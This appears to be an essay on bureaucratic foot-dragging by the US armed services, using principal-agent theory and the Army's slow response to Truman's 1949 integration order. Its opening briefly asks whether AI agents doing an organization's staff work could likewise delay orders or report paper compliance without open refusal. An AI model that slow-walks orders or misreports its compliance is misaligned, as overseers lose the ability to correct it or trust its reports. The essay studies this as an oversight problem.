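# Bureaucratic foot-dragging by the US armed services, and whether AI-run organizations could reproduce it

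## What counts as foot-dragging, and who gives the orders

On 1 October 1949 the US Army told its commanders that every military job was now open to Black soldiers, by order of Gordon Gray, the civilian Secretary of the Army. Some commanders took this to mean they could place Black specialists in white units, and began to do so. On 27 October officials on Gray's staff sent a second message forbidding this unless the Army Department ordered it, according to *The Fahy Committee Versus the Department of Defense*, a chapter of the Army's official history of racial integration.

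Nobody had refused an order, but many of the jobs that were open on paper were in white units, which stayed closed. This is usually called foot-dragging: carrying out an order more slowly or less fully than one could, without openly refusing it. Presidents have long complained of it. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt said that changing anything in the Navy was "like punching a feather bed", because the bed looked the same afterward. The historian Richard Kohn repeats the remark in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002) and adds that the armed forces can leave a decision unimplemented or carry it out in a way that defeats its purpose.

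Foot-dragging is one reason secretaries of defense keep worrying about the military's influence, even though it doesn't resemble a coup. In a 2021 article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, Kohn and the political scientist Peter Feaver point out that the United States has never had a serious coup attempt by its military. Yet they write that almost every secretary of defense since the 1940s has taken office worried that the military had gained too much influence under his predecessor.

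### The chain of command

A civilian directive here means an order from the president, the secretary of defense or a service secretary, or a duty that Congress sets by law. A service means the Army, Navy, Marine Corps or Air Force as an organization with its own staff, budget and leadership.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command of the military describes two lines of orders. Orders for military operations go from the president to the secretary of defense (who since September 2025 has also used the title Secretary of War), then to the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run operations in a region such as the Middle East or in a field such as cyberspace. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass these orders along but commands no forces. Orders about recruiting, training, equipment and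 personnel go from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the civilian secretaries of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. A uniformed chief assists each secretary. The Marine Corps has its own chief but answers to the Navy's secretary.

Racial integration, the purchase of armored vehicles and the rules on who may serve fall mainly under the services' line of authority. A combatant commander can say that his troops need a vehicle, but he normally depends on a service to buy it. A purchase normally needs what the Pentagon calls a requirement, an approved statement that the forces need a capability.

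The services have little legal room to argue. The secretary of defense has authority over the whole department, each service secretary has authority over the affairs of his own service, and each chief works under his secretary's direction. The practical difficulty is in the staff work. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Army's chief of staff presides over the Army Staff, sends its plans to the secretary with his advice, and acts as the secretary's agent in carrying out the plans the secretary approves. The Army Staff also writes the detailed instructions for approved plans, supervises their execution and reports on the Army's efficiency, so the organization that drafts a plan and oversees it also describes the result to the secretary.

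The arrangement is a practical necessity, since no secretary could write the assignment rules for an army by himself. But it means that civilians learn largely from the services themselves whether the services have followed civilian orders.

The Defense Department's size makes this worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists more than 2.8 million people at over 4,800 sites. The secretary of defense has his own office to help with policy, budgets and program evaluation, and its civilians are there partly to oversee the services. Kohn thought the chairman's staff, on the military side, was more competent and more focused than the secretary's, and often framed the choices before civilians saw them. He was writing as an alarmed critic of the Clinton years, and others may dispute his ranking of the two staffs. It is easier to document that civilians depend on the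 services for information. When Harry Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in 1948, even the committee he set up to examine their practices needed the services' own papers and witnesses. The text of his order, the National Archives' *Executive Order 9981*, directs government departments to give the committee information and servicemembers to testify when it asks.

Turnover among senior leaders can further weaken the civilian side. In September 2026 the Army and the Navy both had acting secretaries, and the Army's vice chief of staff was doing the chief's job. The Congressional Research Service says leadership changes since January 2025 could affect how the department carries out strategy, but it offers no evidence that they have slowed any particular order.

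### Congress as a second superior

The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both, but forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress has used these powers to create Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and it gave both commands legal powers of their own. In the defense act for 2023, it directed the secretary of defense to set up a joint headquarters in the Indo-Pacific region. It has also sometimes limited the money available for withdrawing troops or equipment from a command. The Senate confirms the senior civilians and officers.

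Congress also has trouble seeing what happens to its orders. The Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to directly track what the combatant commands spend, because the money usually passes through the services first.

Officers can also maneuver between their two civilian superiors. Feaver and Kohn write that politically skilled officers have learned over several generations to balance the president against Congress. One officer privately admitted to Kohn that his job on Capitol Hill was to get back a billion dollars that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had cut from his service's budget request. This is a single anonymous anecdote, and it differs from foot-dragging because the officer was asking one civilian authority to overrule another.

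### Four conditions

Political scientists often describe these relations in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The preference gap is the difference between what the principal wants done and what the agent would choose. Monitoring is whatever the principal does to learn how the agent is carrying out the task. Shirking is when the agent pursues his own preference instead of his superior's. Foot-dragging is one kind of shirking, along with disobedience and hostile leaks to the press, according to the summary of Feaver's theory in *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003).

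The charge is easy to make. A secretary in a hurry may see foot-dragging in every delay, and his critics may see none anywhere. Delay or half-measures count as foot-dragging here only when four conditions hold:

- a civilian gave an order;
- the agent understood it;
- the agent could have done more, or done it sooner;
- the agent did not openly refuse.

It is sometimes unclear whether an order has been given at all. Feaver and Kohn recall that during Donald Trump's first term it became necessary to repeat that a tweet is not an order. A tweet plainly showed what the commander in chief wanted, but an officer who waited for the formal order before acting on it was not dragging his feet.

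When an order is vague, it is harder to show that subordinates understood it. Gray's 1949 plan opened jobs to Black specialists but did not clearly provide for them to serve in white units. His staff could therefore claim to have read him correctly, although Gray called their message a violation of his policy. Vagueness can be the fault of the superior or the work of the staff who drafted the order for his signature.

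Most disputes are about whether the agent could have done more. Truman's order called for equal treatment "as rapidly as possible", but with due regard for the time needed to make changes without harming efficiency or morale. An officer could therefore cite morale as a reason for delay and stay within the order's wording. Truman's own committee wanted segregation to end but did not insist that the Army end it at once, partly because it expected serious administrative confusion. So the reformers themselves accepted some of the slowness of 1949. Showing that an agent held back requires a comparison, such as with another service that did the same thing faster or with the same service after someone began to press it.

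None of the four conditions concerns motive. An officer who hates an order and deliberately sets it aside meets them, and so does one who doesn't object to the order but keeps putting it last because he prefers his other work. The preference gap is much wider in the first case, but the superior gets the same result in both.

### What foot-dragging is not

Part of an officer's job is to advise civilians before they make a decision. Feaver and Kohn expect officers to raise awkward questions and sensible objections at that stage, in private and within the chain of command, and they say that obedience does not require carrying out every whim instantly. Once a civilian has made a lawful decision, however, they say officers must carry it out fully.

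Foot-dragging is harder to identify when the civilian has asked for options. Civilians like to decide late and keep several courses open, while officers want one clear decision early so that they can plan. Feaver and Kohn observe that when officers are slow to supply alternatives, civilians see foot-dragging. Often the delay reflects only these different working habits. But a request for options is itself an order, and a staff that hides a workable option meets all four conditions.

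Open opposition, however fierce, differs from foot-dragging because a superior whose subordinates drag their feet may not know that anyone opposes him. When Bill Clinton announced in 1993 that he would end the ban on openly gay servicemembers, Kohn writes, the Joint Chiefs resisted, floated rumors of resignations, encouraged retired officers to rouse Congress and the public, and then more or less openly negotiated a compromise. Kohn regards this as a grave breach of civilian control, but Clinton knew who opposed him and what they wanted, and could decide how to respond.

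Some maneuvers that limit a president's options also fall outside the definition. In the 1970s the Army's chief of staff built reserve units into the design of combat divisions so that no president could fight a large war without calling up the reserves. Kohn lists this as one of the ways officers have used their influence, but he does not describe it as a slow or partial response to any order, so it does not count as foot-dragging.

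Refusing an illegal order is a duty, not foot-dragging. The duty is narrower than many officers believe. Feaver and Kohn reject the view, which they attribute to several chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, that it extends to immoral or unethical orders, because military law allows disobedience only when an order is illegal. They also oppose resigning in protest, because even threatening to resign would be a way of imposing the military's preferences on elected leaders. An officer who dislikes a lawful order can argue against it before the decision and can give Congress his honest opinion if a committee asks. After the decision, he is supposed to obey.

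The remaining possibility is that a service cannot carry out an order because it lacks the money, the trained people or the factory. An organization can also be slow at everything, in which case its slowness over one order is little evidence that it is resisting that order.

### The six forms

Foot-dragging takes at least six forms in the cases that follow. They are easier to recognize in ordinary life, where most people have seen all of them and used a few themselves.

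1. The agent describes current practice as compliance. A teenager whose parents tell him to start helping around the house hands them a list of the chores he already does.
2. The agent accepts the order but keeps a limit that cancels its effect. A shop manager whose head office tells her to accept returns puts up a sign saying so, and keeps the rule that customers must not have opened the box.
3. The agent lets a request lapse in procedure. A tenant asks for a repair, and the form travels between the letting agent, the landlord and the insurer until the lease runs out.
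4. The agent supplies a lesser substitute. A husband who promised to bake a birthday cake comes home with muffins.
5. The agent rations through standards and priorities. A manager under instructions to allow working from home approves it for anyone with five years' service and a spare room with a door.
6. The agent puts study, training and certification before action. A man whose wife wants the fence painted spends the spring comparing paints.

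The forms overlap, and a service can use several at once. The first two easily lead to paper compliance, in which a service reports obedience in its documents but doesn't change its practice. All six also have honest versions, since some requests really do need an insurer's approval and some fences need the right paint. The form alone therefore never shows whether a service dragged its feet, so each case has to be tested against the four conditions.

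The rest of the text is organized by the six forms. The Army's response to Truman's order illustrates the first two. The case of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq illustrates the request that lapsed and the lesser substitute. Surveillance drones for Iraq are the example of rationing, and the end of the ban on openly gay service is the example of long preparation.

### Why the question extends to AI

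An AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps. In an AI-run organization, such agents do most of the staff work and make most of the routine decisions, under human superiors. Much like a service secretary, those superiors would rely on their subordinates for plans, instructions and reports on whether anyone followed them. Foot-dragging involves no open break with authority, so people who watched only for refusal or revolt could miss it.

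## Why delay can be safer for a service than refusal

A superior can easily respond to an officer who openly defies him. When General Douglas MacArthur publicly attacked Harry Truman's decision to fight the Korean War for limited aims, Truman knew whom to blame and fired him. If an officer merely delays, the superior has to notice the delay, find out whether anyone could have gone faster, and decide whether punishing that person is worth the trouble.

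Peter Feaver put these uncertainties at the center of *Armed Servants* (2003). In the leading theory until then, which Samuel Huntington published in 1957, civilians let officers run military affairs and professional officers obey in return. Feaver thought this left out how civilians get obedience from day to day. He borrowed the principal-agent approach from economics, where the usual example is an employer who can't watch an employee all the time. The employee in that example shirks by working less, but a military staff can work long hours and still be shirking if it is working on something other than what the civilian wanted.

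### The order of moves

Feaver's model is a game in the technical sense: each side chooses according to what it expects the other to do. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether the model suits African democracies, describes its parts in detail. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, set out the conditions under which a service shirks. The moves come in this order:

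1. The civilian gives an order and chooses how closely to monitor the service.
2. The service chooses to work, which means doing what the civilian wants, or to shirk.
3. If the service shirks, the civilian may or may not detect it.
4. If the civilian detects it, he may or may not punish it.

In the first move, the civilian chooses how closely to watch the service, based largely on the effort involved and the risk to the work. Relying on what political scientists call fire alarms takes little effort, because these are outsiders, such as journalists and think tanks, who have their own reasons to complain when something goes wrong. "Police patrols", such as audits, inspections and compulsory reports, take more. More intrusively, he can take back part of the job and do it himself, which may damage the work if he knows less about it than the officers do. A civilian who believes that the service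 shares his aims will therefore watch it lightly.

The service can carry out the civilian's policy, or it can shirk, which gets it more of the policy it prefers but risks punishment. Feaver assumes that officers care about policy, their honor and their freedom to run their own affairs. Civilians can punish them with budget cuts, forced retirement (sometimes at a lower rank) or a court-martial. Closer monitoring is itself a punishment, since officers dislike it.

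Most principal-agent models assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish him. Feaver dropped that assumption, because a civilian may be too weak politically to punish a general, or may not think it worth a fight. The condition for shirking, as Sulmasy and Yoo give it, fits on one line. A service shirks when

gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of punishment.

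The gain from shirking is what the service gets by following its own preferences, minus what it would get by obeying. Shirking becomes more likely when the preference gap widens, when detection or punishment becomes less likely, or when punishment becomes lighter. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance and severity of punishment, so it is small if any one of these is very small. For example, a president who detects all shirking but never punishes it will not deter it.

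Sulmasy and Yoo think the 1990s were like this. Civilians watched military operations closely, even picking bombing targets in the Kosovo campaign, but Bill Clinton was in no position to remove a popular general such as Colin Powell. Owens reports much the same explanation from Feaver, and adds that MacArthur's dismissal had kept officers' fear of punishment high during the Cold War. But Owens also claims that the Clinton years had practically no civilian oversight, which is a different explanation. Nobody recorded how likely officers thought they were to be punished, so a historian can always infer from their resistance that they expected to get away with it. This makes it hard to choose between the two explanations.

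### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the condition works. A civilian orders a service to give up an old practice. The service gains 1 for each year it keeps the practice, and would lose 10 if it were punished.

If the service openly refuses, the civilian is certain to see the refusal and has a 0.9 chance of punishing the service. The expected penalty is 1 × 0.9 × 10 = 9. Even if refusal saved the practice for two years, the service would gain only 2.

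If the service delays for two years instead, the civilian has a 0.3 chance of detecting the delay and then a 0.2 chance of punishing it. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6. The two years are still worth 2, so the service's net gain is 1.4.

Now suppose the civilian monitors better and punishes more readily, so that the chances rise to 0.9 and 0.5. The expected cost of delay becomes 4.5, and delay stops paying. He has to improve both, because either change alone would leave the service slightly ahead:

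| What the service does | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment | Expected cost | Gain over two years | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2 | −7.0 |
| Delays | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | +1.4 |
| Delays under better monitoring only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | +0.2 |
| Delays under readier punishment only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Delays under both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | −2.5 |

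There are reasons to expect the real chances of detecting and punishing delay to be low too. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (Wood, 2026) takes several of them from the economist Gordon Tullock, who imagined an organization with ten levels in which the people at each level carry out 90% of their orders. Only 35% of what the top wanted gets done at the bottom (0.9 to the tenth power). Real organizations repeat their orders and check on them, so the figure is only an illustration. But because orders can go unfulfilled at any level, a service chief has an innocent explanation for almost any shortfall, and a civilian can't easily tell whether the chief shirked or his subordinates let him down.

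Staff work is also hard to inspect. Wood points out that anyone can see whether a mechanic has changed a tire, but a quick look at a war plan doesn't show how much effort went into it. The Joint Chiefs have at times refused even to show the secretary of defense the logs of their discussions.

Punishing a service chief also hurts the president who does it. The chief's decades of expertise and connections make him hard to replace, and because the public generally thinks well of the military, a quarrel with him loses the president support. A president is therefore less likely to punish a chief for a report that arrives four months late than for an open refusal.

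Better monitoring may also lead officers to bargain over an order's terms before it is given, since they can no longer quietly delay it afterward. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect civilians and officers to bargain more over how much the president commits to a crisis when new technology lets civilians see more and officers feel they are losing autonomy.

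### Waiting out the superior

A service that delays may also outlast the order. Presidents leave office and secretaries resign, and their successors may drop an order or forget it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an order has a 25% chance of lapsing each year. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, so its chance of lapsing is 44% within two years and 68% within four.

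This can make delay worthwhile even under a strict superior. In the last row of the table, the service lost 4.5 by delaying and gained 2. If a lapse would let it keep its old practice for another six years, a 44% chance of that is worth about 2.6. The total gain is then about 4.6, slightly more than the loss, so delay is again worthwhile. A service that had obeyed at once might gain little from the lapse, because it would have to rebuild what it had already given up.

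Sulmasy and Yoo write that some officers appear to see civilian leaders as temporary office holders they can outlast. They cite no survey or testimony for this. Yoo was also hardly neutral, since he had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department and the article is mainly about that administration's disputes with military lawyers.

A change of superiors can also hurt an agency that has followed the old ones. *About Face* (Swain, 2014) describes how this happened to the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator. In the 1970s, the commission had begun to champion consumers actively, in line with the views of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw it. Then the subcommittee's membership changed, the new members favored business, and the commission lost part of its budget in 1979. An agency with that experience has a reason to go slowly even when it doesn't object to its orders.

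Some orders are harder to outlast than others. Jeffrey Donnithorne, an Air Force colonel and scholar, lists four features of a policy that leave a service less room in carrying it out: specific wording, an early start, durability and ease of enforcement. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly 2021), written by an Air Force officer, applies this list to three disputes involving the Air Force. In one, the Air Force proposed in 2013 to retire the A-10, a plane built to attack targets on the ground. Congress forbade it in specific terms that took effect at once, and wrote restrictions into eight consecutive annual defense acts. Leading members of the relevant Senate committees came from states with A-10 units, so the Air Force had little hope that they would lose interest.

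In the dispute over women in combat aircraft, waiting didn't prevent the change. In December 1991 Congress repealed the law that kept women from flying these aircraft. President George H. W. Bush obtained a commission to study the question, the commission recommended keeping women out, and the Defense Department went on refusing to assign them. The Air Force trained women to fly fighters and bombers, then confined them to teaching. Clinton took office in January 1993 and ordered the services to open combat flying to women. This wasn't clearly foot-dragging, because the 1991 law permitted the assignments but didn't require them. But it shows that waiting is risky, because the next president may want the change more than the current one does.

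### More than one superior

The model so far has a single civilian, but a real service has several superiors who often disagree. The political scientist Deborah Avant argued that such divisions give the military more freedom. She thought civilians had firmer control in Britain, where a parliamentary system joins the executive and the legislature.

Division among superiors lowers the chance of punishment, since one may reward what another would punish. Wood illustrates this with the 1949 dispute over the cancellation of the aircraft carrier *United States*. Admirals took their case to congressional hearings, and Navy officers leaked information about the Air Force's bomber purchases to the press. The Navy still lost the carrier, but Wood maintains that such opposition, or the threat of it, has repeatedly pushed presidents into larger defense budgets than they wanted.

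A split within the executive branch could have the same effect. If a service knows that the president doesn't much care about an order from the secretary of defense, it can expect a milder punishment for ignoring the order.

Harnly's cases suggest that division between the president and Congress helps a service less reliably than Avant's argument implies. In the A-10 dispute, the Air Force had President Obama's support and hoped to save $4.2 billion, but Congress controlled the money and overruled them both. In 2018 Donald Trump proposed a separate Space Force. The Air Force opposed it, and most of Congress did not want it. Trump set up a joint space command on his own authority and ordered the Defense Department to draft a plan for the new service, which Congress created in December 2019. Harnly attributes these outcomes to the different powers the Constitution gives the two branches. Often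 only one branch has the authority that matters for a decision, so support from the other achieves little.

The Air Force did better after losing the argument over the Space Force. Congress fixed the new service's personnel and budget but left most other matters vague, with deadlines years away, so the Air Force had wide latitude in setting up a service it had opposed. Harnly doesn't claim that the Air Force used this latitude to drag its feet. Harnly measures autonomy, which an obedient service may also have, and three cases from one service can't show how often division helps.

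### Rival services as a source of information

A civilian who can't judge one service's excuses may be able to learn from another service that can. *Agency Theory* lists rivalry between the services among the fire alarms. Wood would go further and lift many of the legal restrictions that keep each service to its own kind of warfare. If two services do the same task, a civilian can compare them. By Wood's account, Franklin Roosevelt discovered how thin his own chiefs' staff work was only when he saw the better-supported British plans during the Second World War.

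In Wood's most relevant case, the Air Force had instructions after World War II to plan nuclear attacks that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe. Instead, it planned to bomb targets deep inside the Soviet Union, because it preferred that kind of bombing. It gave way in 1951, after General Lauris Norstad saw that if the Air Force neglected the task, the Army and the Navy might develop their own nuclear weapons to do it. In this case, the rival services not only exposed the shirking but also threatened to take over the work, which gave the Air Force a reason to comply without any civilian having to punish it.

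The A-10 came out of a similar rivalry. The Army had given up most of its airplanes in return for the Air Force's promise to support its troops from the air. When the Air Force neglected that promise, the Army developed attack helicopters, and the Air Force responded with the A-10. Wood adds that the Air Force has kept the plane for fear of losing the mission. That fits poorly with Harnly's account, in which the Air Force tried to retire the plane and Congress stopped it. Rivalry is a better explanation for why the Air Force built the A-10 than for why the plane stayed in service after 2013.

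Rival services don't always inform on each other. Wood observes that they try to spread budget cuts and increases evenly among themselves. If they all dislike an order, none of them has much reason to report that the others are slow to carry it out. Wood also concedes that wider competition could simply raise the defense budget, unless civilians use what they learn from it to move money to the service that performs better.

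### Professional norms

The main objection to Feaver's model is that many officers don't decide whether to obey by weighing the chance of being caught and punished. Huntington's professional officer carries out lawful orders even when he is unlikely to be caught disobeying, because he regards that as part of being an officer.

Feaver answers this by including honor among the things officers want. In the example, delay under the lax superior left the service 1.4 better off than obedience would have. If delaying also lowered its officers' self-respect by more than 1.4, they would obey. Including honor lets the model account for professional norms, but an analyst who can give honor any weight can make the model fit any outcome. *Agency Theory* raises a similar problem with Huntington, who comes close to defining professionalism as obedience and then using it to explain obedience. Feaver's model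 is easier to test after a visible change, such as a new inspection or a dismissal, because an observer can see whether the service's conduct changes too.

A sense of honor may also make officers less willing to refuse an order than to delay it. An officer knows that refusing is disobedience, but he can sincerely believe that he is being careful when he asks for one more study.

Donnithorne's reply to the objection starts from sincere officers of this kind, whom he calls principled agents. *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, The Strategy Bridge's review of his 2018 book on the subject, treats his work as an extension of Feaver's theory. The article *Principled Agents* also builds on that theory, and argues that each service interprets an ambiguous policy through its own culture. In Vietnam, for example, the Air Force wanted to bomb the North, while the Army wanted a large ground force in the South.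 Wood attributes such differences largely to budgets and prestige, but officers may also have believed what their careers had taught them about how to win wars.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a service has misread a vague order because of its own habits, a clearer order should solve the problem. If it is delaying on purpose, it will respond to the clearer order with a new reason for delay, and the civilian will have to watch more closely or punish someone.

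## Answering an order by describing current practice: the Army in 1949

On 26 July 1948, Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9981, which declared a policy of "equality of treatment and opportunity for all persons in the armed services" regardless of race, color, religion or national origin. The order, as published by the National Archives, does not mention segregation. It required the policy to take effect "as rapidly as possible, having due regard to the time required" to make changes "without impairing efficiency or morale".

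Truman's advisers deliberately left segregation out of the order. *The President Intervenes*, a chapter of the official history of integration that Morris MacGregor wrote for the Army (1981), describes the drafting. Philleo Nash, a White House specialist on minorities, argued against condemning segregation or spelling out integration. He wanted the president to call for equal treatment and tie it to military efficiency. He expected the services, guided by a White House committee, to find out for themselves that they couldn't treat people equally in segregated units. The wording also suited Truman because he was running for election and didn't want to offend segregationist voters more than he had to. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked for an order without deadlines, and Truman agreed.

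An order of this kind sets a standard, and its recipients can claim they already meet it. Kenneth Royall, the civilian Secretary of the Army, sincerely believed the Army did. Oscar Ewing, one of the order's drafters, recalled that Royall read it twice and said he "wholeheartedly" approved.

Truman made his aim clearer three days later, when a reporter asked him whether equal treatment in the armed forces meant "eventually the end of segregation". He answered yes, according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1948), but refused to set a date.

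The order also created a committee of seven to examine the services' practices and recommend changes. It became known as the Fahy Committee after its chairman, Charles Fahy, a lawyer from Georgia and former solicitor general. Royall tried to keep anyone who had spoken publicly against segregation off the committee. He objected especially to Lester Granger, who had criticized him, but Truman appointed Granger anyway.

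The committee first met on 12 January 1949, nearly six months after the order. During that time the Army changed almost nothing, according to *Service Interests Versus Presidential Intent*, another chapter of MacGregor's history. In March 1949 the Adjutant General, who sends out the Army's orders, told commanders that the Army's racial policy would stay in force but that it would be "strategically unwise" to republish it while the committee was meeting.

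### The policy and the case for it

The policy, Circular 124, followed the advice of the Gillem Board, a group of generals that had studied the Army's use of Black soldiers after the war. Circular 124 kept Black soldiers in separate units and limited them to about 10% of the Army. In return, the Army was to form Black units that generally resembled white ones, and to let qualified Black soldiers work in "overhead" units, which did the housekeeping on Army posts.

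The Fahy Committee reported in *Freedom to Serve* (1950), its final report, that the Army had converted 19 units from white to Black in three years, mostly of types in which Black soldiers already served. In one overhead unit at Fort Knox, 109 of the 165 Black soldiers were cooks, kitchen apprentices, military policemen, firemen, laborers or truck drivers. The Army had also approved regular surveys of the jobs that Black soldiers could fill, but according to the committee, it never conducted them.

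Royall and General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, defended the policy before the committee on 28 March 1949. Bradley conceded that integration would simplify administration and spread battle losses more evenly between the races. His main objection was morale, which he said depended on soldiers' confidence in themselves, in each other and in their leaders. He doubted the Army could achieve such morale if it forced integration on its men before the country was ready. Many Army leaders expected white soldiers, who were disproportionately southern, to refuse orders from Black superiors. Royall said he was reluctant to force a pace faster than was consistent with efficiency and morale, nearly repeating Truman's own clause.

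Test scores also supported the Army's position. The Army gave every recruit a General Classification Test, which was meant to measure how readily he would absorb training. As of March 1949, 67.2% of white soldiers had scored 90 or above, compared with 38% of Black soldiers. The committee accepted these figures and attributed the gap to unequal schooling.

The Army's best argument was that the Navy and the Air Force set higher minimum scores, while the Army depended on the draft and had to take men the others turned away. In November 1948 the Army was 9.83% Black, the Air Force 6%, the Navy 4.3% and the Marine Corps 1.79%. Army planners calculated that the Black share of the Army could reach 21% if the country mobilized five million men. In April 1948 Royall asked Forrestal, his superior, to impose one standard on all the services, and Forrestal declined in October. The Army therefore had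 a real problem, and Fahy's staff agreed that moving large numbers of low-scoring men into white units at once would be dangerous.

The Army's case was weaker on combat. Bradley cited the record of the 92nd Division, a Black division that had fought in the Second World War. But segregation had concentrated men with low test scores in the Black units. The Army had learned during the war that a white unit became dangerously weak when more than 5 to 10% of its men were in the lowest test grade, but according to *Freedom to Serve*, it sent Black units into battle with 49% of their men in that grade. A poor record under those conditions was weak evidence of how the same soldiers would have fought in mixed units.

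The Army had some evidence on that question too, because about 2,500 Black volunteers had fought in platoons attached to white companies in the winter of 1945. The Gillem Board considered the experiment a success, and three out of four white soldiers surveyed said that serving beside Black soldiers had changed their attitude. The Army decided not to publish the survey during the war because it thought the experiment unrepresentative and feared the reaction.

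### Johnson's directive and the first reply

The first attempt to turn Truman's policy into instructions was a draft directive that would have integrated all the services by 1 July 1950. Thomas Reid, the civilian chairman of the Personnel Policy Board that Forrestal had set up, and Brigadier General Charles Lanham, the board's chief of staff, drafted it on 28 February 1949. Forrestal resigned on 3 March and, as one of his last acts, asked them to send the draft to the service secretaries for review. The secretaries approved of a common policy in principle but disagreed about what it should contain, and the board shelved the draft.

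Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, signed a much looser directive on 6 April. He repeated Truman's policy and told the services to judge people on individual merit. They were to assign "qualified" Black personnel without regard to race, although some segregated units would remain. Each service was to reexamine its policies and send him a detailed plan by 1 May.

Reid, who was responsible for the draft, had second thoughts about it. He warned the services' representatives on 8 April that a reply should not simply repeat present practices. A few days later he admitted to Johnson that the directive "permits almost any practice under it", as MacGregor recounts in *The Fahy Committee Versus the Department of Defense*.

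Johnson seems to have had a stricter reading of Truman's order available. On 18 April Johnson (1949) sent Fahy a letter with an enclosed commentary, which an archive's catalogue describes as interpreting the order to mean desegregation, not merely separate but equal treatment. His directive to the services had not gone that far. The directive changed nothing on any Army post, but it helped Johnson's reputation. The New Republic's 1949 article *The Integration of the U.S. Military* credited him with speeding up reform by ordering the services to report.

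The Army replied on 21 April, ten days early. It could reply quickly because it was describing what it already did. It offered statistics to prove that its existing program guaranteed equal opportunity, and it ignored the request for future plans.

The next day Royall wrote to warn Johnson that Forrestal had assured Congress the administration would not abolish segregation by a sudden order, and that southern senators would remember this if Johnson issued one. Royall was entitled to give this advice. His warning also shows that he knew segregation was at stake, even though the Army's reply had left that out.

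Reid concluded that the Army had a poor policy and was administering it satisfactorily. Some members of his board were ready to let each service follow its own policy, but Reid could compare the Army's reply with that of the Air Force, which had answered the same directive with a plan to integrate many of its Black personnel. In May Johnson publicly approved the Air Force's plan and rejected the Army's reply. He gave the Army until 25 May to submit "specific additional actions".

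### How the committee learned to read the replies

Fahy nearly accepted the Army's first reply. He was new to military language and thought the proposals would lead slowly but surely to integration. E. W. Kenworthy, the committee's executive secretary, doubted that they would. One evening in April he invited Fahy to his home to meet Roy Davenport, a Black civilian who worked in the Army's manpower administration.

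Fahy handed out copies of the reply and said he was inclined to recommend approval. The Black officers present agreed. Then he asked Davenport, who said it wasn't worth the paper it was written on. Although the reply seemed to promise sweeping changes in Army training, Davenport explained that personnel specialists at the training centers would soon find that its vague language allowed their existing procedures, which excluded many qualified Black soldiers. Fahy reread the document in a corner of the room, and the others saw him flush with anger.

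MacGregor pieced this story together from interviews with the participants, some held more than twenty years later, so they may have embellished the details over time. But Davenport's method was sound. He asked what a clerk at a training center would do differently the morning after the document arrived, and found that nothing would change.

On 28 April Davenport and Major James Fowler, a Black West Point graduate and personnel officer, took the committee through the Army's own records. Every month the Army listed how many men it was authorized to have, and how many it actually had, in each of its 490 occupational specialties. The figures were broken down by race. In 198 of the specialties, or 40%, there were no places for Black soldiers at all. (MacGregor puts this figure in the April testimony, while the committee's report dates it to August 1949.)

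The schools were even more restricted. Of the 106 courses open to recruits after basic training, only 21 had places for Black soldiers. The other 85, or 80%, were closed to them, though the committee and MacGregor both give the figure as 81%. The Army reserved 1,741 spaces in the courses for white soldiers and 82 for Black soldiers.

The Army denied that this was discrimination. It argued that Black units didn't use the full range of specialties, so training Black soldiers for jobs their units didn't have would be wasteful. This was logical if one accepted segregation. The Army wouldn't send a Black recruit with a high score to radio school because he couldn't become a radio repairman, and he couldn't become one because no Black unit needed one. A staff officer could defend each rule by pointing to the one before it, and a reply that described the rules one by one would make them look reasonable.

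The same records also showed that the Army was short of men in many of the closed jobs. The committee printed a sample of ten specialties from February 1949, including these five:

| Specialty | Men the Army was short | Places for Black soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeaterman (telephone equipment) | 528 | 4 |
| Pharmacist | 188 | 3 |
| Transmitter attendant | 143 | 0 |
| Telephone operator | 75 | 0 |
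| Portable generator repairman | 66 | 0 |

Across all ten, the Army was short 1,379 men and had 16 places for Black soldiers. Many of the jobs closed to them required no great skill.

These figures helped the committee answer the Army's main defense. Army witnesses had treated the moral case against segregation as valid but irrelevant, because their duty was to keep the Army efficient. On 10 March, Kenworthy had written to Fahy to suggest asking whether the Army had used its Black soldiers efficiently. Royall and Bradley insisted that efficiency had to decide the matter, and the committee could now argue that segregation was inefficient, because the figures showed that the Army was leaving jobs empty while it barred men whose scores qualified them for training.

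The argument applied to soldiers who could qualify for skilled work, but did much less to help the larger number with low scores. Davenport therefore limited his own recommendations to Black specialists, the Army's schools and some way to check that the Army carried out the changes.

In May the committee sent the Personnel Policy Board four recommendations for the Army: open every job, open every school, assign soldiers to any unit according to ability, and abolish the racial quota. Fahy chose recommendations over an outright order because he feared that the Army could accept an order and later set it aside on grounds of national security. He wanted a program running before the committee disbanded.

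### The second reply and the July outline

Royall had resigned by the time the second reply was due, so Gordon Gray, the acting secretary, sent it on 26 May. Gray again defended Circular 124. This time he also named a future step, putting Black companies into white battalions in the combat arms. But the Army would take that step only after observing in detail, over a period of time, how soldiers reacted to the mixing of larger units that it had already begun.

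Gray also argued that segregation helped Black soldiers become leaders, "unhindered and unfettered by overshadowing competition" from better-educated white soldiers. He added that many senior officers thought the Army had already gone too far, and his reply did not open any more jobs or schools to Black soldiers.

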